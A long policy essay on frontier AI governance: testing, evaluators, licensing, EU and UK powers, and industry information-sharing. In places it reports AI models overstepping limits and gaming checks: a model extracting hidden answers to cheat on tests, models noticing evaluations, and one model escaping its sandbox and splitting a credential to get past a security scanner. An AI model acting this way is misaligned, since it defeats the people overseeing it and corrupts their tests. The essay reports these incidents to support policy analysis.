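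Low success rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If Claude Opus 4.6 needed at least 200 attempts to produce its two working Firefox attacks, a test of ten attempts would have missed the ability at least 90% of the time.

Paying for more attempts can fix this, because they narrow the interval. Errors that affect every attempt in the same way are harder to fix. A tester who gives the model poor instructions or too few tools will get a low score however often the test runs. A capability score is best read as a lower bound, since it shows what the model managed in one particular setup. A new tool can raise the score, as Heron's did.

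Models may also behave differently under test. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported models whose written reasoning mentioned that the situation was probably an evaluation. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because engineers had deliberately installed software that detected the test and cut emissions while it lasted. A model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it, which would make the behavior harder to detect and harder to blame on anyone.

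Even if testers solved all of this and agreed that Heron takes over the reference network in 12% of attempts, nobody would know whether 12% is too much. That depends on how real networks differ from the reference one, how many people would try, and whether defenders have Heron too. Limits for crash-test dummies are based on long records of real injuries, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Developers therefore choose their own thresholds, as both the state laws and the Code of Practice allow.

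Formal standard-setting is also slow. An ISO standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication, and at the pace Epoch AI has measured, the compute used in the largest training runs grows roughly a hundredfold in that time. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for the AI Act's first standards. Illinois's legislators went from the first amendment to the final vote in only weeks, but they could do so because their law leaves the technical content to developers.

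In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's mission alignment team, complained that safety advocates had never produced standards that a government could adopt. If he meant standards of any kind, the Code of Practice is a fairly direct counterexample. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers to warn about AI risk, chaired its working group on technical risk mitigation, and the EU now uses the code. Achiam's complaint is much stronger if he meant performance requirements, since neither Bengio's group nor Anderljung and colleagues in 2023 produced a pass mark for cyberattack skills.

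Companies are partly responsible for the lack of standards. Writing a good test method requires long access to the most capable models, often without their safeguards, and to the results of earlier tests. Companies control both. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, observes that frontier companies also hold much of the relevant expertise. It would be odd to fault outsiders for not writing standards from information they mostly could not see. The complaint still matters in practice, because a legislator who wanted to adopt a numerical limit now would have nothing ready to copy.

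Security is probably the best place to begin. Engineers don't need a theory of how AI causes catastrophes to test whether a training environment can reach the open internet, and the test has a yes-or-no answer. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of new AI regulation but still thinks concrete security requirements make sense here. He cites an internal OpenAI model that exploited a network misconfiguration in September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its defences, which now include cutting off live internet access and using its strongest models to look for vulnerabilities. A government could require much of this today. The standard would have a clear test and pass mark, though passing would not show that a model was safe to release.

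### Developers writing their own rules

Under all these laws, companies set much of the standard they have to meet. CSIS quotes Bengio's argument for outside evaluation, that companies should not "grade their own homework". But outside evaluation is a limited check if the company being evaluated has also set the criteria.

Critics have some support in the history. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed and that the ones that became law match what the industry was already doing. It attributes the similarity between American and European rules partly to the same few companies, and many of the same researchers and civil society groups, advising on all of them. CSIS describes the shared measures as a minimum common denominator.

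Evidence also suggests that companies left to themselves do uneven safety work. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI, so its grades deserve some caution, but whether a firm reports such testing is a factual matter. A separate tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

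Ziosi argues that governments face a dilemma over evidence. If they write detailed rules now, they may lock in bad ones, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it, so that later rules can draw on that evidence. Bailey's argument about the pace of change supports the same approach. Both treat company-written frameworks as a first stage, and Ziosi says explicitly that regulation should not end with SB 53.

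This argument is persuasive for 2025, when legislators did not know what to require, but it gets weaker each year that the frameworks produce no common tests or limits. Much depends on details California has yet to settle, such as how specific a framework must be. The more precise the frameworks are, the more easily a future standards body could compare their thresholds and copy the best.

Lorica does not think AI developers should write their own rules, though he accepts that regulators need their technical input. His preferred model is Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that has tested products against independent standards for more than a century. Such a laboratory can test appliances until they fail as often as it likes, and it learns from thousands of real household fires. An AI equivalent could begin with security and with failures that are common and cheap to study.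 It would lack similar evidence about rare catastrophes, as everyone does, but it would not share the developers' interest in a lenient answer.

Making promises enforceable also makes ambitious promises risky. A developer that commits to 300 attempts per test can break the law by running 200, while a competitor that promises "appropriate testing" is much harder to catch. Public comparison encourages more ambitious promises, since customers, journalists and rival companies can all read the frameworks. Under SB 53, a developer may loosen its framework at any time without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

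## Outside evaluators, government review and licensing before release

Outsiders can read a company's promises in its published safety framework, but under the American state laws the developer still decides whether a particular model is safe enough to release. Proposals for changing this range from inviting in outside testers to requiring a government licence, and they differ most in who can stop a release.

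| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer's own staff | The developer |
| Outside evaluation | An independent group that the developer lets in | The developer; the evaluator can at most publish its objections |
| Pre-release review | A government body | The developer, unless the law also gives the government a power to intervene |
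| Licensing | A government body, or testers it approves | The government, because the developer needs its permission |

Licensing also changes what happens when the government does not act. Suppose a government reviewer suspects that Heron is dangerous but has not finished testing it by the planned release date. The company can release Heron on schedule unless a licensing rule requires it to wait for approval. A power to order models off the market is a middle option, because Heron would stay available unless the government chose to use that power.

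### Testing a finished model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers. This access was generous by the standards of earlier years, but METR still could not get a usable measurement.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR (2026) considered none of these numbers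 robust. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the write-up. According to METR, they were checking for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

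Better measurements would not solve every problem with testing only the finished model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers, argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many of these risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which no test of the model can reveal. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught that summer's incident involving OpenAI's systems and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was hoping to be let inside the companies when it wrote the paper, but its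 argument about procedures seems right.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A different approach is to examine the company's reasoning. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals with misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that a model was very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If such a model did exist, though, Anthropic thought its defences only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Avoiding one therefore depends heavily on no such model existing, or on it being too weak to do much.

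In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) asked whether Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

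Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

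Outside reviewers agree that risk is low, but not all of their reasons will apply to the next model. Good alignment training might carry over, but limited capability will not, since the next model is supposed to be more capable. There are signs that capability was already becoming less limited in July. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

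### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. On October 15 the company announced that six METR staff had started. They can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, though it can require narrow redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

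When outside evaluators get deeper access, the public may have to take more of their findings on trust. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a great deal of internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in outline what was missing. By contrast, METR based the October review on a single document and published it without any redactions.

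It therefore matters whether evaluators deserve the trust. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR does not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside from an audit. He also objects to the comparison with banks, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. He wrote a month before the arrangement began, and the ban on vetoes addresses some of his worry about independence, but only a law could address his objection that Anthropic can revoke access.

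OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee level" access on September 12. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published its principles for assessors ten days later. One principle is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before anyone discloses them. Security researchers usually give software companies this time, but the practice works less well when a model has a dangerous tendency that nobody knows how to remove, because the company may never find a fix.

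On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months. What employees say is publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
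| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; later, its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities, within the chosen run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, without pay. Nothing published about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

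This is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the pledge. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, researchers from Nightingale warned in December that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the company fell short, but points out that the assessors are credible and that OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

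The restriction on internal-only models is probably the most damaging one. Customers and journalists can test released models themselves, so the public most needs outside reports on the internal ones. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In 2024, OpenAI gave that committee the authority to delay releases, so the findings will reach people who can act on them even if the public never reads them.

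The evaluators have also negotiated the right to describe what they were not allowed to see. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Readers can then tell whether an evaluator found no problems or lacked the access to look for them. None of the evaluators at either company can stop a release.

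### Licensing, from Altman's testimony to an executive order

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. A month later, OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Many people suspected OpenAI, a market leader, of trying to keep out competitors.

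A licence can apply to a company, a training run or a release. A licence to release a model would not cover the developer's internal use of it before release. A licence to train comes early enough to cover that use, but the regulator would have to decide before there is any model to test. Licensing the company avoids this problem because the regulator can judge the company's security and past conduct instead. The regulator can also revoke the licence later, but of the three options, this one gives officials the most power over a firm they dislike.

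Altman later changed his mind, or at least his emphasis. In May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a European-style system of prior approval, he said it would be "disastrous". The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409, issued at the start of June 2026, called for a voluntary framework for frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Under the framework, developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and officials would assess the models' cyberattack skills with a classified benchmark. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that in the same week OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law and Altman met congressional leaders.

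Thirty days is enough for a useful test but not a thorough one. Ruling out a 1% success rate on a single simulated attack takes about 300 failed attempts, as calculated in the previous section, or ten a day for the whole period. A 30-day window also starts late. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public on April 7, the window would have opened on March 8, twelve days after Anthropic's staff began using the model.

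On June 12, less than two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In early November the news site The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

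### Is this licensing?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, thinks the administration's framework amounts to licensing in practice. The administration states in the order that the framework is voluntary and that nobody needs permission.

The administration's account has some merit. Anthropic's models were already on the market on June 12, so what happened to them resembles a product recall more than a refused licence. The department used export-control powers that the order did not create. OpenAI limited its release in response to a request. There is no public sign that any company has had to apply and wait for an answer.

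But a request is harder to refuse once the government has shown what it can do. Any developer that watched a competitor lose its two best models for 19 days has a strong reason to cooperate with a "voluntary" review, and to delay a release if an official asks. Conner is right if the test is who can stop a release, because the American government has been able to do so since June and companies know it.

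This arrangement may not even qualify as licensing. An applicant for an ordinary licence can find out what the requirements are and how long the decision should take, and can usually appeal a refusal. Developers have no published requirements, timeline or appeal process. The government can block a model but cannot give them an approval they can rely on. For a company planning a release, this is arguably worse than the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023. It is also worse for the public, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model for good, bad or political reasons.

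The legal basis is also odd. Export controls cover transfers to foreigners, and the Commerce Department presumably has power over a release because a model offered online has customers in many countries. The controls give the department much less power over a model that an American company keeps for its own use.

### Secret standards

Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark's tasks secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or not, and some would probably be useful to attackers. Schools keep exam questions secret for the first reason, but they still publish the syllabus and the pass mark. Conner lists which models the framework covers and who has access to it among the open questions, and officials could answer both without helping anyone cheat.

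A standard is much less useful if only officials and a few companies can read it. Small developers cannot prepare for it, other governments and the states cannot copy it, and outside scientists cannot find its mistakes. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises the order partly for leaving nobody with the relevant expertise in a position to catch errors, and partly for creating "trusted partners" without criteria for choosing them. Its proposed fixes would leave the benchmark classified, but the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres to check the evaluation standards, and NIST would publish criteria for the partners. This seems a sensible compromise, and the government would give up very little secrecy.

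Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, makes a broader case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra says that evidence is missing and that it must be public. Competing companies rarely share details privately, so they learn mostly from what others publish. Scientists outside the companies, who would bear the risks of a catastrophe without sharing the profits, cannot take part without public evidence. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

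Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. She was writing about evaluators and companies, but her argument applies more strongly to a government framework, because a government can force companies to comply. If METR makes a mistake about Anthropic, it publishes a misleading report, but a mistake in a classified benchmark could lead a government to take a safe model off the market or approve a dangerous one, and outsiders would not know which had happened.

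### Britain's institute has access but no powers

Britain's AI Security Institute has a strong reputation and publishes results, including those on Mythos Preview, but it cannot require companies to do anything. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that the institute "is not a regulator" and depends on companies' cooperation. Cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, or that anything will happen if it considers a model dangerous and the company disagrees.

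The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and recommends how to close each. They include the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and to restrict or halt deployment, and the absence of independent verification of companies' claims and of safety evidence before release. Closing all of these would bring Britain fairly close to licensing, although the committee presents its plan as targeted legislation combined with a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It wants ministers who answer to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable.

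The argument for keeping the institute's position informal is that this may be why companies give it access, since they may share less with a body that can punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. One option would be to separate the testers from whoever has the power to stop a model, so that companies could still talk frankly to the testers. This would only partly work, since whoever held that power would presumably act on the testers' findings.

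Goodwill also has limits that neither the institute nor the companies control. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company could be unable to show the institute a model even if it wanted to. A British statute would not remove that obstacle, but it would give the company a competing legal duty and the government a reason to negotiate.

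A British power to halt deployment would also have limited reach. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that they are outside British jurisdiction. Britain could keep a model off its own market, but it is doubtful that a company would delay a worldwide release because of that. This may be why the committee also asks for an international convention.

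### What the EU's AI Office can do

The EU has a bigger market and, since August 2, 2026, the powers that the British committee wants. The AI Act gives them to the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can ask for access to the model through an API or to its source code.

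The Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

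A provider of a general-purpose model does not need permission to release it in Europe, so none of this amounts to the prior approval that Cruz asked Altman about. A provider that has signed the Code of Practice sends the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market, but does not have to wait for approval. EU officials, like American ones, can pull a model after release. In the EU, however, the Act specifies what the Commission may ask for and on what grounds, and a developer can challenge the decision in court. The AI Office still has no numerical pass mark to apply, for the reasons given in the previous section, so a provider will have a lot of room to dispute a finding of "serious" risk.

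A power to withdraw a model has little effect once the developer has published the weights. The British committee treats such irreversible releases as a separate gap. A government that wants to be able to stop the release of an open-weight model has to act beforehand, and neither the EU nor Britain has a rule that makes developers wait.

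## Voluntary sharing of lessons from deployment

Lessons-sharing means that a developer tells others what it learns from a model in use. Most of it is voluntary, so the developer decides whom to tell and how much. For example, Heron broke into a practice network after its release, and other companies could test for the same problem only because Heron's developer reported the break-in.

| Form | Typical content | Who receives it |
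|---|---|---|
| Published retrospective | What a company expected, what happened and what it changed | Anyone |
| Misuse report, or threat report | Cases in which a company caught people abusing its models | Anyone |
| Private exchange | Technical details, such as working jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) | Other companies in the arrangement |
| Information for governments | Briefings, threat intelligence, access for testing | Officials |

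The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a paper from an industry body, distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a developer formally notifies an authority of a particular event, usually because the law requires it. The next section covers compulsory reporting.

### Learning by gradual release

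Gradual release, also called staged release or iterative deployment, lets developers discover uses that testers did not think of. The developer opens a model to a few users, watches what they do, fixes what goes wrong and then admits more users. An early failure affects few people, and the developer can use it to improve the next round of tests and safeguards.

A small release also limits what the developer can learn. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every 10,000 sessions. A pilot of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of showing no such failure, and the developer needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the developer then releases the model more widely, it should expect about 1,000 failures in ten million sessions. Early users also differ from later ones, because a company that picks its first customers carefully will pick few spammers. A pilot is therefore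 probably better at revealing accidents than misuse.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Customers did not receive the model itself, so OpenAI could monitor use and cut them off. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the first two years. The company started with a private beta, reviewed what customers planned to build, limited their usage, and ran small pilots before allowing new kinds of use.

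OpenAI caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than it had feared. Some sent spam promoting dubious medical products, and others used the model to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had paid particular attention to political influence campaigns, and had also prepared for people writing malware with Codex, its programming model.

OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because people in earlier influence campaigns had written long, misleading articles by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts and found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts that draw attention to misleading content could be the greater danger. The cap's small effect would have been hard to discover in a laboratory because it depended on how real customers behaved.

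Academic benchmarks also suited OpenAI's needs poorly. Some measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every problem together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers mostly wanted the model to write. OpenAI developed its own measures, along with classifiers (software that sorts text by type) to detect content such as hate speech and self-harm. It used both to improve the training data for later models.

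OpenAI is fairly frank about its mistakes in the post. It had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, and had filtered toxic training data less aggressively than it might have. It had also been slow to act on some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. But it published no figures from the pilot and no breakdown of misuse by type, so readers cannot tell how small a "little effect" was. OpenAI believed that its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but it published no comparison. It was exploring ways to release statistics on safety incidents that year.

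Three months later, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs issued a joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). It asked providers to "publicly disclose lessons learned" about safety and misuse so that the industry could adopt and improve on them. It also asked providers to document known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft expressed support. The statement set no deadline or format for these disclosures and put nobody in charge of checking them.

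### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage, first author on the March 2022 post, later left OpenAI, where he had led policy research. In March 2025 he accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, its 2019 language model.

The post he objected to, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, contrasts two views of progress towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. In the older view, it arrives in a sudden leap, and developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. In the view OpenAI now holds, progress is continuous, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. The post presents OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 as an example of the older view.

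GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it feared misuse, and let a few news outlets try a demonstration. It then released a partial version and, months later, released the full model. Many academics thought at the time that the company had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports Brundage's reply that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that none of this depended on assuming a sudden leap. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he thought the post treated concerns as alarmist and implied that a company should keep releasing models unless it had overwhelming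 evidence of imminent danger.

Brundage seems right about the history, since iterative deployment means releasing a model in steps and sharing the findings. But the lack of a disaster after GPT-2's release does not show how much caution was justified, because one would expect that outcome whether the fears were exaggerated or the caution worked. OpenAI and Brundage both favour gradual release, but they disagree about what a developer should do while it lacks evidence. Gradual release does not settle that, because it produces evidence only once the release has begun. OpenAI also hedges more in its post than Brundage's criticism suggests. It calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive, and allows for limiting riskier models to trusted users.

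### What companies share now

Misuse reports have become a regular practice. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* lists four from 2024, covering state-affiliated attackers, covert influence campaigns, an Iranian influence operation and other deceptive uses. Political manipulation features heavily in these reports, though it had been less prominent than OpenAI expected in 2022. OpenAI may have expected it too early, but the reports may also emphasize it because the company looked hard for it. The Frontier Model Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about the reports' main lessons.

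The Forum also runs the main private exchange. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattack (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Only members receive the information, and they may use it only for listed purposes such as improving safeguards and tests.

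Little is known about the effect of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It also says the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts in biology and cybersecurity that could serve either good or harmful ends. In May the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not say what they were. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether or how the Forum enforces it. The commenter still sees an advantage in a private channel, because a company's lawyers may let staff tell a rival things they would never let them publish.

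Governments get some information directly. Under agreements OpenAI announced in August 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes tested its o1-preview and o1 models. The Forum has no comparable channel yet, and in May it was still exploring what its members could appropriately share with officials.

Companies can also answer a common questionnaire that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes online under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. One question is whether the company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers only "yes". Asked how it shares information about incidents, OpenAI listed direct contact with customers and partners, disclosures required by law, and public posts about incidents with a broader impact. These answers let readers compare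 companies' stated procedures, but they contain no statistics and describe no particular incident, so another developer could not use them to fix anything. The OECD is now piloting a second version of the framework.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is much more useful to other developers. It is about an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff saw failures that their tests had missed. In one case, they told the model to post an experiment's results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the experiment's own instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub.

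In another case, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program was running, so that the scanner never checked the whole credential. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss this because each step may look acceptable.

OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to create new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When staff replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the rest to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. But it gave no detection rate, and replaying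 known failures is a fairly easy test for safeguards designed in response to them. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praises the company for pausing and for describing the problems in detail, but he does not accept monitoring as a lasting solution if models keep trying to get round their restrictions and get better at it.

### When the public is part of the experiment

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public", which he thought no other industry could get away with. The people who receive medical spam never agreed to help test GPT-3, unlike users, who accept some of the risk when they choose to use a new model.

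Developers can answer part of this objection by releasing a model first to their own staff, as OpenAI did with the long-running model, or to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But an internal release can still affect outsiders. OpenAI's model posted a new training method on GitHub as part of a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and copied it. Several later record-setting entries cite the post, including one submitted by an Anthropic model. This doesn't seem to have harmed anyone, but a working cyberattack could have spread in the same way.

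Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. Mythos Preview was a large jump in hacking skill, so Anthropic would have learned rather little about what attackers could do with it by watching how customers used the previous model.

Gradual release also works better for some harms than others. Spam is frequent and the harm is mostly recoverable, so a developer can learn from the first thousand cases. If the first case could kill thousands of people, the developer has to learn enough from tests and near misses to prevent it.

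All of this assumes that the developer can withdraw the model after releasing it. A developer that has published the weights can still learn from misuse that others report, but can apply the lessons only to its next model. OpenAI noted in 2022 that its lessons applied mainly to models offered through an API.

### Why companies hold back

Companies choose which failures to describe, and a problem they have fixed is easier to publish than one they haven't. OpenAI's accounts from 2022 and 2026 mostly describe problems it had found and addressed. Such accounts can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how many problems remain.

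Some details are also dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak helps attackers until every affected developer has fixed the flaw, so developers have good reason to share it privately. But private channels tend to cover only the dangers that somebody has already listed. The Forum limits its exchange to major risks to national security and public safety, so a report of GPT-3 writing medical spam would probably not have qualified. Companies still need to publish surprises like that one, because much of the value of deployment comes from them.

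The Forum warns that companies share less when they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. It therefore wants companies to be able to take part in such exchanges without triggering a duty to report to regulators. This would encourage members to be frank with each other, but it could also give a company a respectable alternative to telling a regulator about events the regulator ought to know about.

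American antitrust law is another obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors, and company lawyers worry that talks about safety could look like one. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of companies that distil a rival's models without permission. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors doing this. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Sharing this information would protect the companies' own products, so antitrust fears probably explain some of their reluctance.

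The Just Security article was written by people who helped develop a proposal to change the law, and not everyone accepts its account. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But legal uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

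The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would exempt from antitrust law good-faith exchanges about listed security risks, including distillation by hostile states, help with weapons and loss of human control. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and had almost no purpose other than addressing those risks. Exchanges of price or cost information would not be exempt. The bill would also let competitors agree to delay or limit a model's development or release if they first notified the Justice Department.

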